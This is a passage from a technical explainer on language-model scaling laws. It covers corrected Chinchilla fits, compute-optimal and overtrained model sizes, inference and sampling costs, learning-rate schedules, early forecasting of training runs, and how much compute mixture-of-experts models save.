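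Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, reached a similar conclusion mostly by calculation. They started from the corrected Chinchilla formula and calculated what Kaplan's team would have seen if it were true. In Chinchilla's family of models, the embedding parameters, which link the vocabulary to the model's vectors, make up half the total when the rest of the model has about 10 million parameters. Pearce and Song left these out and simulated models in Kaplan's size range, from under a thousand parameters to 1.6 billion. The simulated data gave an exponent of 0.78, or 0.74 with DeepMind's original constants. They then trained five tiny models and found an exponent of 0.49 counting all parameters and 0.74 without the embeddings.

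The two explanations overlap because many models use the same matrix for the embeddings and the output layer. Pearce and Song set out to explain the published exponent of 0.73, which Kaplan's team had obtained by adjusting a raw exponent of 0.88 for their oversized batches. Porian and colleagues give a fuller explanation, accounting for both exponents and using compute budgets about a thousand times larger.

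These errors all shrink as models grow. They were so harmful because developers extrapolated from small runs. When compute rises a thousandfold, the recommended model size becomes 155 times as large with an exponent of 0.73, but only 32 times as large with an exponent of 0.50.

### Correcting the Chinchilla fit

DeepMind's paper also contained an inconsistency. Its training curves and isoFLOP curves implied about 20 tokens per parameter, but the constants from its direct fit implied far more. Besiroglu and colleagues reconstructed the data for 240 of the runs from the positions and colours of dots in one of the paper's charts, and refitted the formula.

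| | DeepMind's fit | Corrected fit |
|---|---|---|
| E | 1.6934 | 1.8172 |
| A | 406.4 | 482.01 |
| α | 0.3392 | 0.3478 |
| B | 410.7 | 2085.43 |
| β | 0.2849 | 0.3658 |
| Exponent for model size | 0.46 | 0.51 |
| Best size for Gopher's budget | 40 billion | 72 billion |
| Tokens per parameter at that size | 59 | 18 |

DeepMind's team had averaged the errors over all runs instead of adding them up, so the fitting software stopped before it found the best constants. One of the paper's lead authors confirmed this. The paper had also rounded β to 0.28, which alone changes the data term by about 13% at 100 billion tokens. Besiroglu and colleagues noticed the problem because the paper's error range was implausibly narrow. They calculated that such precision would have required about 600,000 training runs.

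The corrected constants are still uncertain. The standard error of B is more than half of B. The exponent for model size is much less uncertain, with a standard error of about 0.02, because errors in the separate constants partly cancel.

In *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) found another flaw: the published sizes of DeepMind's models differ by up to 15% from the sizes calculated from their published dimensions. The optimum stayed at about 20 tokens per parameter whichever sizes they used. Deliberately multiplying every size by the same factor changed the recommended ratio but kept it constant across compute budgets. Adding the same number of parameters to every model made the ratio drift as compute increased. Leaving out the vocabulary matrices has a similar effect.

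Fitting a parabola to an isoFLOP curve also introduces error. A parabola is symmetrical, but the real curve is lopsided unless α and β are equal, so the parabola's lowest point is slightly off. The error grows if the test models are spread too widely or aren't centred on the best size. Czech, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2*, examined the isoFLOP data that Meta published for Llama 3, whose largest model took 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOPs to train. At that budget, the parabolas gave a token count about 60% higher than a direct fit to the same data. If the direct fit is right, following the parabolas would waste 6.5% of the compute, worth about $1.4 million at the prices they assumed. The two methods agreed once they removed the badly centred and nearly flat curves.

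### What moves the optimum

Twenty tokens per parameter is a measurement from one family of models and one collection of text. Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, argue that the exponents α and β are nearly the same for all current language models, both close to one third, while the coefficients A and B depend on the data and the architecture. If so, the best number of tokens per parameter is (B/A)³ and doesn't change with compute. A change in architecture or text that raises B/A by 10% would then raise this number by a third. Theirs is a position paper with evidence from refitting other researchers' runs, but the corrected Chinchilla exponents of 0.35 and 0.37 are close to one third.

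The best ratio of training tokens to parameters depends on the tokenizer. *Compute Optimal Tokenization* (2026) reports isoFLOP experiments with tokenizers that cut text into pieces of different lengths. The best number of bytes of text per parameter was nearly constant, so the best number of tokens per parameter falls as tokens get longer. If 20 tokens per parameter is best when tokens average four bytes, 16 should be best when they average five.

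The evidence on how data quality affects this split is less clear. DeepSeek reported in 2024 that better text favours larger models and fewer tokens per parameter. It found an exponent of 0.578 for model size on OpenWebText2, a collection of pages shared on Reddit. Porian and colleagues got 0.518 on the same collection and suspect that DeepSeek's runs were long enough to repeat some of the text.

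Unusual architectures can have a very different optimum. *Compute-Optimal Scaling Laws for Spiking Language Models* (2026) studies models whose artificial neurons communicate in pulses, as in the brain. At 10²⁰ FLOPs, it puts the optimum at 2.44 billion parameters and 7.1 billion tokens, or about 3 tokens per parameter. The corrected Chinchilla formula gives an ordinary model 0.85 billion parameters and 20 billion tokens for the same budget. *Stabilizing Native Low-Rank LLM Pretraining* (2026) makes a smaller architectural change, replacing each large matrix with the product of two thin ones, and finds that the optimum shifts slightly towards smaller models and more tokens. Mixture-of-experts models complicate the calculation further because they have inactive parameters.

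It is also uncertain whether the best ratio of tokens to parameters changes with scale. The corrected Chinchilla constants imply a slow fall, from 23 at 10²⁰ FLOPs to 16 at 10²⁶, but the error in the exponent is large enough that there may be no trend. Meta's published exponent for Llama 3 implies a rise of about 19% for every tenfold increase in compute, but most of that rise disappears in the direct fit by Czech and colleagues. A constant ratio is therefore a reasonable assumption for ordinary models, but a developer planning a very large run would do better to measure the optimum with its own data and architecture.

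### More layers or wider ones

A model with a given number of parameters can have many narrow layers or a few wide ones. Kaplan and colleagues thought the choice mattered little because, for example, a model with 6 layers and a width of 4,288 had a loss within 3% of one with 48 layers and a width of 1,600. But on their own curve of loss against compute, making up a 3% difference in loss would take about 80% more compute.

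Liu and Gore offer a theory of the best shape. A wider model has more room to represent different features of the text without their interfering with each other, and more layers help because their separate errors partly average out. They estimate that the loss from limited width d is p/d and the loss from a limited number of layers ℓ is q/ℓ, where p and q are constants. A model has about 12d²ℓ parameters, so for a fixed size the sum of the two is lowest when

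d/ℓ = p/(2q)

Width and depth should therefore grow in proportion. Liu and Gore estimate from DeepMind's runs that the best ratio of width to depth is about 64, and they calculate that any ratio from 20 to 180 raises the part of the loss above the floor by less than 5%. By their scaling law, offsetting a 5% increase would take about a third more compute, so models at the ends of that range still need substantially more compute. Chinchilla, with 80 layers and a width of 8,192, has a ratio of 102. Gopher had the same number of layers and twice the width, for a ratio of about 205, just outside the range.

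The figure of 64 rests on limited evidence. The Pythia models, which Liu and Gore also used, cover a narrow range of sizes. The Farseer models all have the same ratio of width to depth, so they can't show which ratio is best. Models with wide layers often run faster, as in the experiments of McLeish and colleagues, and Hoffmann and colleagues made their models somewhat shallower than earlier research recommended to gain speed. Since the loss changes little near the middle of the range, a developer can reasonably choose whichever shape in that region runs fastest on its chips.

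### Testing a claimed 16-fold gap

IsoFLOP curves also help compare different kinds of model, because each kind can have its own best size. A widely cited 2025 result was that diffusion language models, which fill in masked tokens, need about 16 times as much training compute as ordinary next-token models to reach the same loss. Wang and colleagues tested this with about 1,700 models. They trained nine kinds of diffusion model at the same five budgets as their ordinary models, with seven to ten sizes per budget, and compared the lowest points of the curves.

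| Diffusion model | Compute needed, relative to an ordinary model |
|---|---|
| Whole sequence at once, scored by the older method | 17.8 |
| The same models, scored by exact likelihood | 12.8 |
| Blocks of 32 tokens | 9.6 |
| Blocks of 32, with separate encoder and decoder | 7.8 |
| Blocks of 8, with separate encoder and decoder | 4.6 |
| Blocks of 4, with separate encoder and decoder | 3.0 |

The older method gives only an upper bound on a diffusion model's loss, and it assumes the model fills in tokens in random order. In practice, these models usually fill in the tokens with the most confident predictions first. Scoring them in that order removed more than a quarter of the gap without changing the training.

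The remaining reductions come from better designs, and comparing these fairly depends on how one counts FLOPs. The basic block design processes a masked copy and a clean copy of every sequence, so each training step takes about twice the computation of an ordinary step. Applying 6ND to the length of the text alone would miss the second copy and make the gap of 9.6 look like about 5. The encoder-decoder design avoids much of the extra work by sending the clean text through one group of layers and the masked text through another. When Wang and colleagues repeated the older comparison with exact counts and a few other changes, they got 17.8, slightly more than the original 16.

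The division of compute between model size and training data matters just as much. According to the corrected Chinchilla formula, a model four times too large or too small needs about 1.9 times as much compute to reach the same loss. If diffusion models behave similarly, testing one at such a size could make a true 7.8-fold gap in compute look like a 15-fold gap. The encoder-decoder models also have to divide their layers between the encoder and the decoder. Wang and colleagues tried many divisions for each model and found that the best share for the decoder depended almost entirely on block size. It was about 69% of the layers for blocks of 8 tokens and 77% for blocks of 32.

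The difference in loss between ordinary and encoder-decoder models was within 2% of the prediction at a budget three times larger than any used in the fits. But a developer can't simply choose the smallest blocks, because a model with smaller blocks generates fewer tokens at once, and fast generation is the main attraction of diffusion models. Wang and colleagues used the same learning rate and batch size for every model to match the earlier study. Porian and colleagues showed how much such a choice can distort a scaling law, so tuning each design separately might change the multiples again.

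## How long to train, and when to stop a run

A compute-optimal model has the lowest loss for its training budget, but it is larger than most developers want. A smaller model can reach the same loss if it trains on enough extra text. This takes more compute during training but less each time someone uses the model. The best length for a run therefore depends on how much the developer expects the model to be used.

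### The price of a smaller model

We can estimate how much more compute a smaller model needs to reach the same loss from the corrected Chinchilla formula of Besiroglu and colleagues. At the optimum, the loss due to limited size, s, is nearly equal to the loss due to limited data, 0.95s. Halving the number of parameters multiplies the size term by 2^0.3478, or 1.27, which adds 0.27s to the loss. To cancel this, the data term has to fall from 0.95s to 0.68s, which takes about 2.5 times as many tokens. Training half the parameters on that many tokens takes 1.26 times the FLOPs.

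These are the ways to reach the lowest loss available on the budget of DeepMind's Gopher:

| Parameters | Tokens | Tokens per parameter | Training FLOPs | Relative to the optimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 72 billion | 1.3 trillion | 18 | 5.8 × 10²³ | 1 |
| 36 billion | 3.3 trillion | 93 | 7.3 × 10²³ | 1.26 |
| 24 billion | 8.4 trillion | 350 | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | 2.1 |
| 18 billion | 24 trillion | 1,300 | 2.6 × 10²⁴ | 4.5 |

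Halving the model's size once requires little extra training to reach the same loss, because the loss curve is flat near the optimal size. The extra training needed then rises steeply as the model shrinks further. Below about 15% of the optimal size, or 11 billion parameters here, no amount of text is enough to reach that loss.

Bergsma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling with Collapse*, used the same trade-off to plan a family of models called Celerity. They estimated that a model trained on 234 tokens per parameter would have 62% fewer parameters than the compute-optimal model but take 67% more FLOPs to train. Doubling that compute would shrink the model by only about 11 more percentage points.

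### Counting the cost of use

Running a model takes only a forward pass, or about 2N FLOPs per token for a model with N parameters. Sardana, Portes and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal*, therefore proposed choosing the model that reaches a given loss with the least compute over its lifetime:

lifetime compute = 6ND + 2NT

D is the number of training tokens, and T is the number of input and output tokens the model will process in use. In one of the paper's examples, a developer wants to match the quality of a compute-optimal 13-billion-parameter model and expects to serve 2 trillion tokens. Training a 7-billion-parameter model to that quality takes 0.7 × 10²² more FLOPs, but serving it takes 2.4 × 10²² fewer, which cuts total FLOPs by 17%. If the developer instead wants to match a 30-billion-parameter model and expects to serve 10 trillion tokens, the best choice has 13.6 billion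 parameters and saves 28%.

Sardana and colleagues used DeepMind's original constants. With the corrected ones, the 36-billion-parameter model in the table overtakes the 72-billion one after serving about 2 trillion tokens. The 24-billion model overtakes the 36-billion one at about 20 trillion, and the 18-billion model overtakes the 24-billion one at about 114 trillion. A service that processes 100 billion tokens a day would pass these points after three weeks, seven months and three years. A developer has to guess the demand before training starts, which is hard.

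Some of the demand comes before release. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at tasks and learns from the ones that score well, and generating each attempt takes 2N FLOPs per token. Reflection generated more than 100 million attempts for Beam in four weeks on 10,500 chips. If all the chips ran throughout, that is 7 million chip-hours. Pretraining Microsoft's MAI-Base-1 took about 4.2 million chip-hours on a slightly older chip. Reflection says that running Beam takes a quarter to a third of the compute needed to run many models of its class.

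Recent models have trained for much longer than 20 tokens per parameter. The figures come from Magic, Bu and colleagues and Reflection.

| Model | Active parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per active parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 55.0 billion | 20 trillion | 364 |
| Kimi K2 | 31.7 billion | 15.5 trillion | 489 |
| MAI-Base-2 | 80 billion | 50 trillion | 625 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 48.9 billion | 33 trillion | 675 |
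| Beam | 23.4 billion | 23.8 trillion | 1,017 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 13.3 billion | 32 trillion | 2,411 |

An ordinary dense model trained at a ratio between 364 and 1,017 would use roughly two to four times the optimal compute. These are all mixture-of-experts models, which have a different optimum, so the actual excess is uncertain.

The formula is also less reliable for such long runs. Sardana and colleagues trained 47 models with 150 million to 6 billion parameters on 10 to 10,000 tokens per parameter. The loss kept falling even at 10,000, but when they fitted the formula only to runs with up to 100 tokens per parameter, it overestimated how much the extra text would help in longer runs. The last rows of the first table are therefore probably too optimistic. Sardana and colleagues also took the steady improvement as evidence against a minimum size below which a model can't match a compute-optimal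 one. This doesn't follow, because a smaller model's loss can keep falling forever without reaching that of the compute-optimal model.

### Training less and sampling more

Developers can also spend compute on use by having a model answer the same question several times. If each answer is correct with probability p, the chance that at least one of k answers is correct, called pass@k, is

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

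A model that is right 10% of the time has a pass@8 of 57%. How this should affect training is in dispute.

Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, argue for small models and very long training. They fixed the compute available per token of output, so a model with half the parameters could take twice as many samples. Then they added a term for the number of samples to the Chinchilla formula:

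L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β + G/k^γ

Shrinking the model now raises the size term but lowers the last term, which moves the optimum towards smaller models. This formula and another that predicts pass@k directly were fitted to 106 models with 5 to 901 million parameters. Both put the optimum at far more overtraining than the Chinchilla formula does.

They also tested the recommendation with real models, each trained with 2.56 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs. On LAMBADA, which tests whether a model can guess a passage's last word, a model with 37 million parameters scored 49.9%, while the best model of roughly Chinchilla proportions, with 455 million parameters, scored 27.3%. The smaller model had trained on about 3,100 tokens per parameter and could take 27 samples, compared with two for the larger one. The small, overtrained models scored higher on all eight tasks, although both ​kinds scored close to zero on some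 of them.

Amer, Dialameh and colleagues (2026), in *FLOP-Efficient Training*, use extra samples as a reason to stop training early. Their algorithm tests checkpoints as the run proceeds:

1. It measures the model's accuracy with one answer per question and fits a curve of the form a(1 − e^(−bF)) + c, where F is the training compute so far. The curve projects the accuracy at the end of the full run.
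2. It takes a few samples per question, up to four for example, and fits an S-shaped curve to estimate the accuracy with more.
3. It looks for the smallest number of samples, K, with which the current checkpoint would match the projected final accuracy. Training so far plus sampling must also take less compute than the full run with single answers.
4. If such a K still exists after a waiting period, ten checkpoints in their tests, training stops.

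Accuracy jumps around between checkpoints, so when the algorithm projects the final accuracy, it ignores any result below the best so far. In one test, the algorithm saved 90.7% of the training compute with this filter and 56.8% without it.

The paper's headline saving of 92% comes from that same test, which evaluated TinyLlama on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems. TinyLlama has 1.1 billion parameters and was trained on about 2 trillion tokens. An early checkpoint, trained with 92.4% less compute than the final model, scored 0.45 points higher when it had eight attempts per problem and the final model had one. Counting the compute for sampling during training reduces the saving to 85.5%.

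This compares eight attempts with one, and the final checkpoint did better when both checkpoints had the same number of attempts. A high pass@k is also useful only if something can pick out the correct answer. A program can do this for code with good tests, but not for most questions. Amer and colleagues tested this with a 3-billion-parameter model that they trained further on mathematics. After 10 billion tokens, at least one of its 32 answers was correct for 67.7% of the problems. Taking the most common answer solved 26.9%, and using a second model's scores to help choose solved 33.3%.

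The saving also shrinks with use, because every query now needs several samples. Suppose early stopping cuts the training compute to a fraction r, and sampling multiplies the compute per query by λ. The developer saves 6ND(1 − r) FLOPs in training and spends an extra 2NT(λ − 1) in use. The two are equal when

T = 3 × D × (1 − r)/(λ − 1)

Amer and colleagues have a 6 where this formula has a 3, because they assume that a training token takes six times as much compute as a token in use. The usual counts, 6N for training and 2N for use, make the ratio three, which halves their bound. For TinyLlama, with r at 0.145 and λ at 8, the saving is gone after about 0.7 trillion tokens of use. In their most generous example the saving covers 70 billion queries, but this assumes that sampling adds only 20% to the compute per query, and eight full attempts would add far more.

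Early stopping therefore suits a model that will have few users or that its developer will soon replace. The two papers conflict less than they seem to, because Amer and colleagues keep the model's size fixed while Roberts and colleagues let it vary. A developer who can choose the size in advance and expects heavy sampling should do better by training a small model for a long time, at least at the small scales Roberts and colleagues tested.

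### Schedules that allow a run to stop

Stopping a run early is harder than it sounds, because developers usually plan the learning rate around a fixed end point. Large adjustments make fast progress at first, but gradient noise then keeps knocking the parameters around instead of letting them settle. Developers therefore lower the rate. Under the common cosine schedule, the rate after t of T planned steps is

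rate = peak × ½ × (1 + cos(πt/T))

A run stopped halfway, when the learning rate is still half its peak, ends with a higher loss than one planned for that length from the start. Extending a finished run is also awkward, because the learning rate is near zero and the developer has to guess how far to raise it again.

The alternative, called warmup-stable-decay, keeps the learning rate constant for most of the run and lowers it only in a short final phase. A developer can save a checkpoint from the constant phase, lower the rate on a copy to get a finished model, and continue the original run at the full rate. Suppose a developer wants models trained on 1, 2 and 4 trillion tokens. With cosine schedules, this takes three separate runs that process 7 trillion tokens in total. If the final phase takes a tenth of each model's training tokens, one constant-rate run with three branches processes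 4.3 trillion.

The same idea reduces the compute needed for scaling studies. In *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, Porian and colleagues needed only one run per model size with a constant learning rate. With cosine schedules, they needed one for every combination of model size and compute budget, which took about twice the compute in total. Decaying the learning rate hardly changes the best way to divide a budget between model size and training data, so a constant rate is good enough for planning, but it wastes compute if the goal is the lowest pretraining loss.

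Even a warmup-stable-decay schedule doesn't make a run fully independent of its planned length. Bu and colleagues derive from optimization theory that the best peak learning rate is proportional to 1/√T, where T is the run's length, and Microsoft used a similar rule, T^(−0.573), for MAI-Base-2. By the first rule, a run extended to four times its planned length should have used half the peak rate from the start.

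### Whether long training makes fine-tuning harder

After pretraining, developers fine-tune a model on examples of the behaviour they want. Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) found in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* that more pretraining can make the fine-tuned model worse. They fine-tuned checkpoints of OLMo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters, to follow instructions. The version pretrained on 3 trillion tokens scored 2% to 3% lower on several tests than the version pretrained on 2.3 trillion, even though it had been better before fine-tuning. They saw no such decline in a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model pretrained on up to 3 trillion tokens.

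Their explanation is that longer training makes a model more sensitive to changes in its parameters. When they added random noise of a fixed size to the parameters of small models, the loss rose more in the models that had trained longer. At some point this growing sensitivity outweighs the benefit of more pretraining.

Later work attributes much of this effect to the falling learning rate. Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, focus on sharpness, a measure of how quickly the loss rises when the parameters move in the worst direction. In simple gradient descent, sharpness tends to grow until it reaches about 2 divided by the learning rate, so lowering the rate lets the model settle where sharpness is higher. Fine-tuning then does more damage to what the model learned before. Researchers have not proved that language models follow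 this rule exactly, though several experiments fit it. Springer and colleagues lowered the learning rate to zero in every run of their small-model experiments, and longer training still made the models more fragile, so a low final rate can't be the whole cause.

Yano, Kiyono and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning*, trained models without decaying the learning rate. Their 8-billion-parameter model had a pretraining loss 0.127 higher than with the best decaying schedule, a gap that would normally mean much of the compute had been wasted. But after fine-tuning, it scored 1.1 points higher on average over three benchmarks. A billion-parameter model gained only 0.3 points, less than the differences among the decaying schedules. *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) reports a similar pattern in 60-million-parameter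 models, where a higher peak rate and a shorter decay reduced forgetting even when they raised the pretraining loss.

These results weaken the assumption behind every compute multiplier, that a lower pretraining loss means a better final model. They are weaker evidence against long training itself. OLMo-1B began to decline at more than 2,000 tokens per parameter, and nobody has shown that this ratio is what matters. Among the six recent models above, only DeepSeek V4 Flash reaches it. Fine-tuning at a low learning rate also helps, as Rofin and colleagues found in four models at the billion-parameter scale. When Roberts and colleagues fine-tuned their overtrained models, the best amount of overtraining fell somewhat but stayed well above the Chinchilla ratio.

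### Ending weak runs early

A developer can also save compute by abandoning runs that will turn out badly. These are hard to identify early because the run with the lowest loss partway through often doesn't have the lowest loss at the end.

Bergsma and colleagues solved this for runs whose loss curves collapse, meaning that the curves have nearly the same shape at every model size once the researchers divide each by its final value. Besides the same number of tokens per parameter, this requires the same shape of learning-rate schedule and the same value of

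τ = B/(ηλD)

where B is the batch size in tokens, η the peak learning rate, λ the weight decay and D the number of training tokens. Weight decay shrinks the effect of old updates, so the parameters behave like an average of recent ones. τ is the length of that average as a fraction of the run. The curves of Meta's Llama 2 models don't collapse, because τ and the number of tokens per parameter varied between sizes.

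Small runs show what the loss curve of a healthy large run should look like. While training a Celerity model with 1.8 billion parameters, the team did not notice the loss rising until 90% of the way through the run. When they compared the loss curve with that of a 500-million-parameter model, they saw that the trouble had begun at about 60%, when the job restarted on a different set of machines. The cause was a numerical fault that appeared only when the software split batches into pieces of certain sizes. The team fixed it and restarted from a checkpoint saved before the trouble began, without having to search the late training data for a cause.

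Collapse also reduces the compute needed to choose settings. Bergsma and colleagues fitted a formula for the curve's shape to runs of a 111-million-parameter model, then used it to compare weight-decay settings in larger models. Because the final loss of an unfinished run is unknown, they look for the value that best aligns the partial curve with the predicted shape. This let them identify settings with almost the lowest final loss after 30% of training for a model with 1.7 billion parameters, and after 10% for one with 3.3 billion. Choosing the run with the lowest loss so far failed for the 1.7-billion model. If a developer tries five settings, stops all the runs at 30% and finishes only the most promising one, the total compute is that of 2.2 full runs instead of five.

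Bu and colleagues extended the method in November 2026 by adding a scaling law for the final loss, so that small runs can predict a large run's actual loss as well as the shape of its curve. At a fraction x of the run, the predicted loss is

L(x) = (1 − Φ(x)) × L₀ + Φ(x) × L(end)

Φ is the shared curve, which falls to 1 at the end of training, and L₀ is a fitted constant. L(end) comes from the scaling law. The method also leaves out a short period at the start of each run, when the loss behaves differently. In a test on a 7-billion-parameter model, its average error was 0.16%, compared with 0.71% for the method of Bergsma and colleagues.

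Bu and colleagues used three checkpoints from the first 23% of MAI-Base-2's training run to forecast its final loss. Abandoning a run of that size at 23% would save about 1.8 × 10²⁵ FLOPs. But they made the forecast after the run had finished and took its end point from Microsoft's scaling law. The forecast therefore gives the loss a healthy run should reach, and a developer would have to notice the real loss drifting away from it. It came within 0.3% of the final loss, which is accurate enough to detect a serious fault but not to choose between two similar recipes. Smaller runs are harder to predict. For models with 10 million to 1 billion parameters trained on one public dataset, the average error ranged from 0.31% to 1.32% depending on the test text, and the worst errors from 3.5% to 6.9%.

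Forecasting also limits the choice of when to stop a run. The curves match only if the runs have the same schedule and the same number of tokens per parameter, so a developer who changes a run's length partway through can no longer compare it directly with the small runs.

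## Using only part of the model for each token

Nearly all the models that developers now train on hundreds of tokens per parameter are mixture-of-experts (MoE) models. A dense model uses every parameter for every token, so increasing how much it can store also increases the compute per token. An MoE model runs only a small part of the network for each token, so it can store more without a proportional increase in compute.

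### How a mixture-of-experts layer works

A standard transformer layer has two parts. Attention mixes information between tokens, and a feed-forward network then processes each token's vector on its own. The feed-forward network usually holds most of the layer's parameters. An MoE layer replaces it with many smaller networks, the experts, and adds a router that picks a few of them for each token. Sarkar, Tang and Zha (2026), in *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal*, describe the steps in a common design:

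1. The router has one vector wᵢ for each expert. It multiplies wᵢ by the token's vector x and squeezes the result to a score between 0 and 1, sᵢ = 1/(1 + e^(−wᵢ·x)).
2. It adds a correction bᵢ to each score and selects the K experts with the highest totals.
3. It divides the original scores of those K experts by their sum, which gives weights gᵢ that add up to 1.
4. Each selected expert processes x, and the layer's output is the weighted sum of gᵢ × fᵢ(x), where fᵢ(x) is the output of expert i.

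Suppose a layer has four experts with scores of 0.8, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.1, and each token uses two. Without corrections, the router picks experts 1 and 2 and gives them weights of 0.57 and 0.43. If expert 2 has been receiving too many tokens, its correction might have fallen to −0.15. Its total is then 0.45, so expert 3 takes its place. The correction affects only the choice of experts, so the weights still come from the original scores and are 0.62 and 0.38.

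The corrections are needed because routers tend to favour a few experts. Those experts learn faster, so the router sends them still more tokens, while the other experts' parameters are hardly used. Uneven loads also waste time, because chips whose experts receive few tokens have to wait for the chip with the busiest one. After each step, the training software raises the corrections of underused experts and lowers those of overused ones.

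Reflection uses this method for Beam, with a small extra penalty for uneven loads within a sequence. Reflection found that routing could become unstable late in training if the corrections kept changing at a constant rate, so it gradually reduced the rate to zero. At the end of pretraining, Beam's busiest expert in each layer handled on average only 1.04 times an even share of the tokens. Some older systems dropped tokens that exceeded an expert's capacity. Microsoft AI eventually moved to a design that processes every token.

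### Total and active parameters

Nearly all of Beam's 501.3 billion parameters are in its experts, based on the dimensions in Reflection's report. Each expert has three matrices of 5,120 by 2,560, or 39.3 million parameters. With 256 experts in each of 49 MoE layers, the experts hold 493 billion parameters. Each token uses eight experts per layer, or 15.4 billion parameters across the 49 layers. Attention, three ordinary feed-forward layers, the vocabulary matrices and the routers add 8 billion that are always active, for a total of 23.4 billion active parameters per token.

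Microsoft AI's *Introducing MAI Thinking 1* gives the corresponding sizes for a model built on MAI-Base-1, which is sparser still.

| | Beam | MAI-Base-1 |
|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | 501.3 billion | about 1 trillion |
| Active parameters | 23.4 billion | about 35 billion |
| Experts used per MoE layer | 8 of 256 | 8 of 512 |
| Share of experts active | 3.1% | 1.6% |
| Share of parameters active | 4.7% | 3.5% |
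| Training FLOPs per token (6ND rule) | 1.4 × 10¹¹ | 2.1 × 10¹¹ |
| The same with all parameters active | 3.0 × 10¹² | 6 × 10¹² |

A dense model of Beam's total size would take 21 times as much compute to train on the same text, but this factor overstates the saving because the dense model would also be better. To measure the saving, researchers have to compare the compute that the MoE model and a dense model need to reach the same loss.

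### How sparse a model should be

Abnar, Shah and colleagues (2025) extended the isoFLOP method to MoE models in *Parameters vs FLOPs*. They trained models at five compute budgets from 3 × 10¹⁹ to 10²¹ FLOPs, varying total size and sparsity. They define sparsity as the share of experts that a token does not use, and it ranged from 0 (a dense model) to 98%. For each budget, they fitted a surface that predicts loss from total size and sparsity.

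At every compute budget, the sparsest models had the lowest loss as long as nothing limited their total size. As sparsity rose, the best total size grew and the best active size shrank. The extra experts gave the model more capacity, and the smaller active size let it train on more tokens with the same compute.

The result changes if the total number of parameters is fixed, for example by the memory of the chips. Sparsity then has a best level, because a sparser model uses fewer parameters to process each token. For models with up to about 500 million total parameters, a dense design was best at most budgets. Larger models did better with high sparsity. For a given total size, the best sparsity fell as the budget grew, presumably because the model already had plenty of tokens and gained more from extra computation on each one.

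Abnar and colleagues also fitted a formula for the loss and tested it on models with 98% sparsity, which they had excluded from the fit. The formula explained 99% of the variation in the data used for fitting but only 68% in these sparser models. The trend towards sparsity is therefore more reliable than any exact prediction for very sparse models.

### How much compute a mixture of experts saves

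Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025), of Ant Group's Ling team, measured the saving directly in *Towards Greater Leverage*. They call it "efficiency leverage", a compute multiplier with a dense model as the baseline.

They trained more than 300 models with up to 28 billion parameters, mostly at budgets of up to 3 × 10²⁰ FLOPs. They first found good learning rates and batch sizes for MoE and dense models separately, which many earlier comparisons had not done. In the main experiment, they enlarged the pool of experts while keeping the number of active experts and the compute per token fixed, so the active share fell from 100% to 0.8%. In other experiments, they varied the size of the experts or the share of active experts that every token uses.

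The multiplier depended mainly on the share of experts active, A, and on training compute, C. The size of the experts also mattered. Tian and colleagues describe it by the granularity G, which is twice the width of the model's vectors divided by the width of an expert. Their fitted formula is approximately

multiplier = (A + 0.0163)^(1.23 − 0.0761 log₁₀C − 0.117 log₂G + 0.0167 (log₂G)²)

These bases for the logarithms reproduce the paper's headline figure. The exponent is negative in the range of interest, so a smaller A gives a larger multiplier. The formula favours a granularity of about 11, close to the 12 that did best in the experiments. With G at 12 it gives:

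| Training compute (FLOPs) | 12.5% of experts active | 3.1% active | 0.8% active |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁰ | 2.6 | 4.6 | 6.3 |
| 10²¹ | 3.1 | 5.7 | 8.4 |
| 10²² | 3.6 | 7.2 | 11.2 |

With 3.1% of experts active, the multiplier grows by about 26% for each tenfold increase in compute. Adding more experts helps less and less. Even with an unlimited number, the multiplier at 10²² FLOPs would be about 14, twice its value with 3.1% of experts active.

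Most values in the last two rows are extrapolated beyond the compute budgets used in the fit, so Tian and colleagues tested the prediction for 10²² FLOPs. They trained Ling-mini-beta, an MoE model with 17.5 billion total and 0.85 billion active parameters, and a dense model with 6.1 billion parameters, both on the same trillion tokens. Training took 5.1 × 10²¹ FLOPs for the MoE model and 3.7 × 10²² for the dense one, by the 6ND rule. Their final losses were within about 0.01 of each other, and the MoE model's average benchmark score was slightly higher, at 45.5 against 44.0. This is good evidence for a roughly sevenfold saving in compute at that scale.

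The formula also roughly agrees with Microsoft AI's multiplier of about 1.35 for going from 256 to 1,024 experts, giving 1.3 to 1.6 depending on compute and the size of the experts. But it shouldn't be extrapolated to runs like Beam's, which used about 10,000 times as much compute as the largest run used to fit it.

An earlier study by Clark and colleagues (2022) found that the advantage of MoE models shrinks as models grow. Tian and colleagues attribute this result to training every model on the same amount of text. MoE models learn more slowly at first and need more tokens before their advantage appears, as the loss curves of Ling-mini-beta and the dense model also suggest.

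### Equal loss but different abilities

Reaching the same loss with less computation is less valuable if the resulting model is worse at useful tasks. Abnar and colleagues compared models with the same pretraining loss and found that sparsity made little difference on tests of language understanding and general knowledge, but sparser models did worse on some reading comprehension tests. They suspect the cause is that sparser models use less computation per token.

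The Ling models do not show this weakness in reading. Ling-mini-beta beat the dense model on both parts of RACE, a set of reading-comprehension exams. It also led by 51.8 to 35.4 on HumanEval-Plus, a programming test, but trailed by 35.7 to 48.0 on BBH, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. Such large gaps suggest that two models with the same loss can have quite different strengths.

If too little computation per token is the problem, letting the model write out its reasoning should help, since each extra token adds another forward pass. Abnar and colleagues tested this on school mathematics problems with existing Qwen1.5 models, only one of which was an MoE model. Its accuracy rose more with each extra word of reasoning than they would expect of a dense model with as many active parameters, though a single MoE model is weak evidence.

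### More tokens for each active parameter

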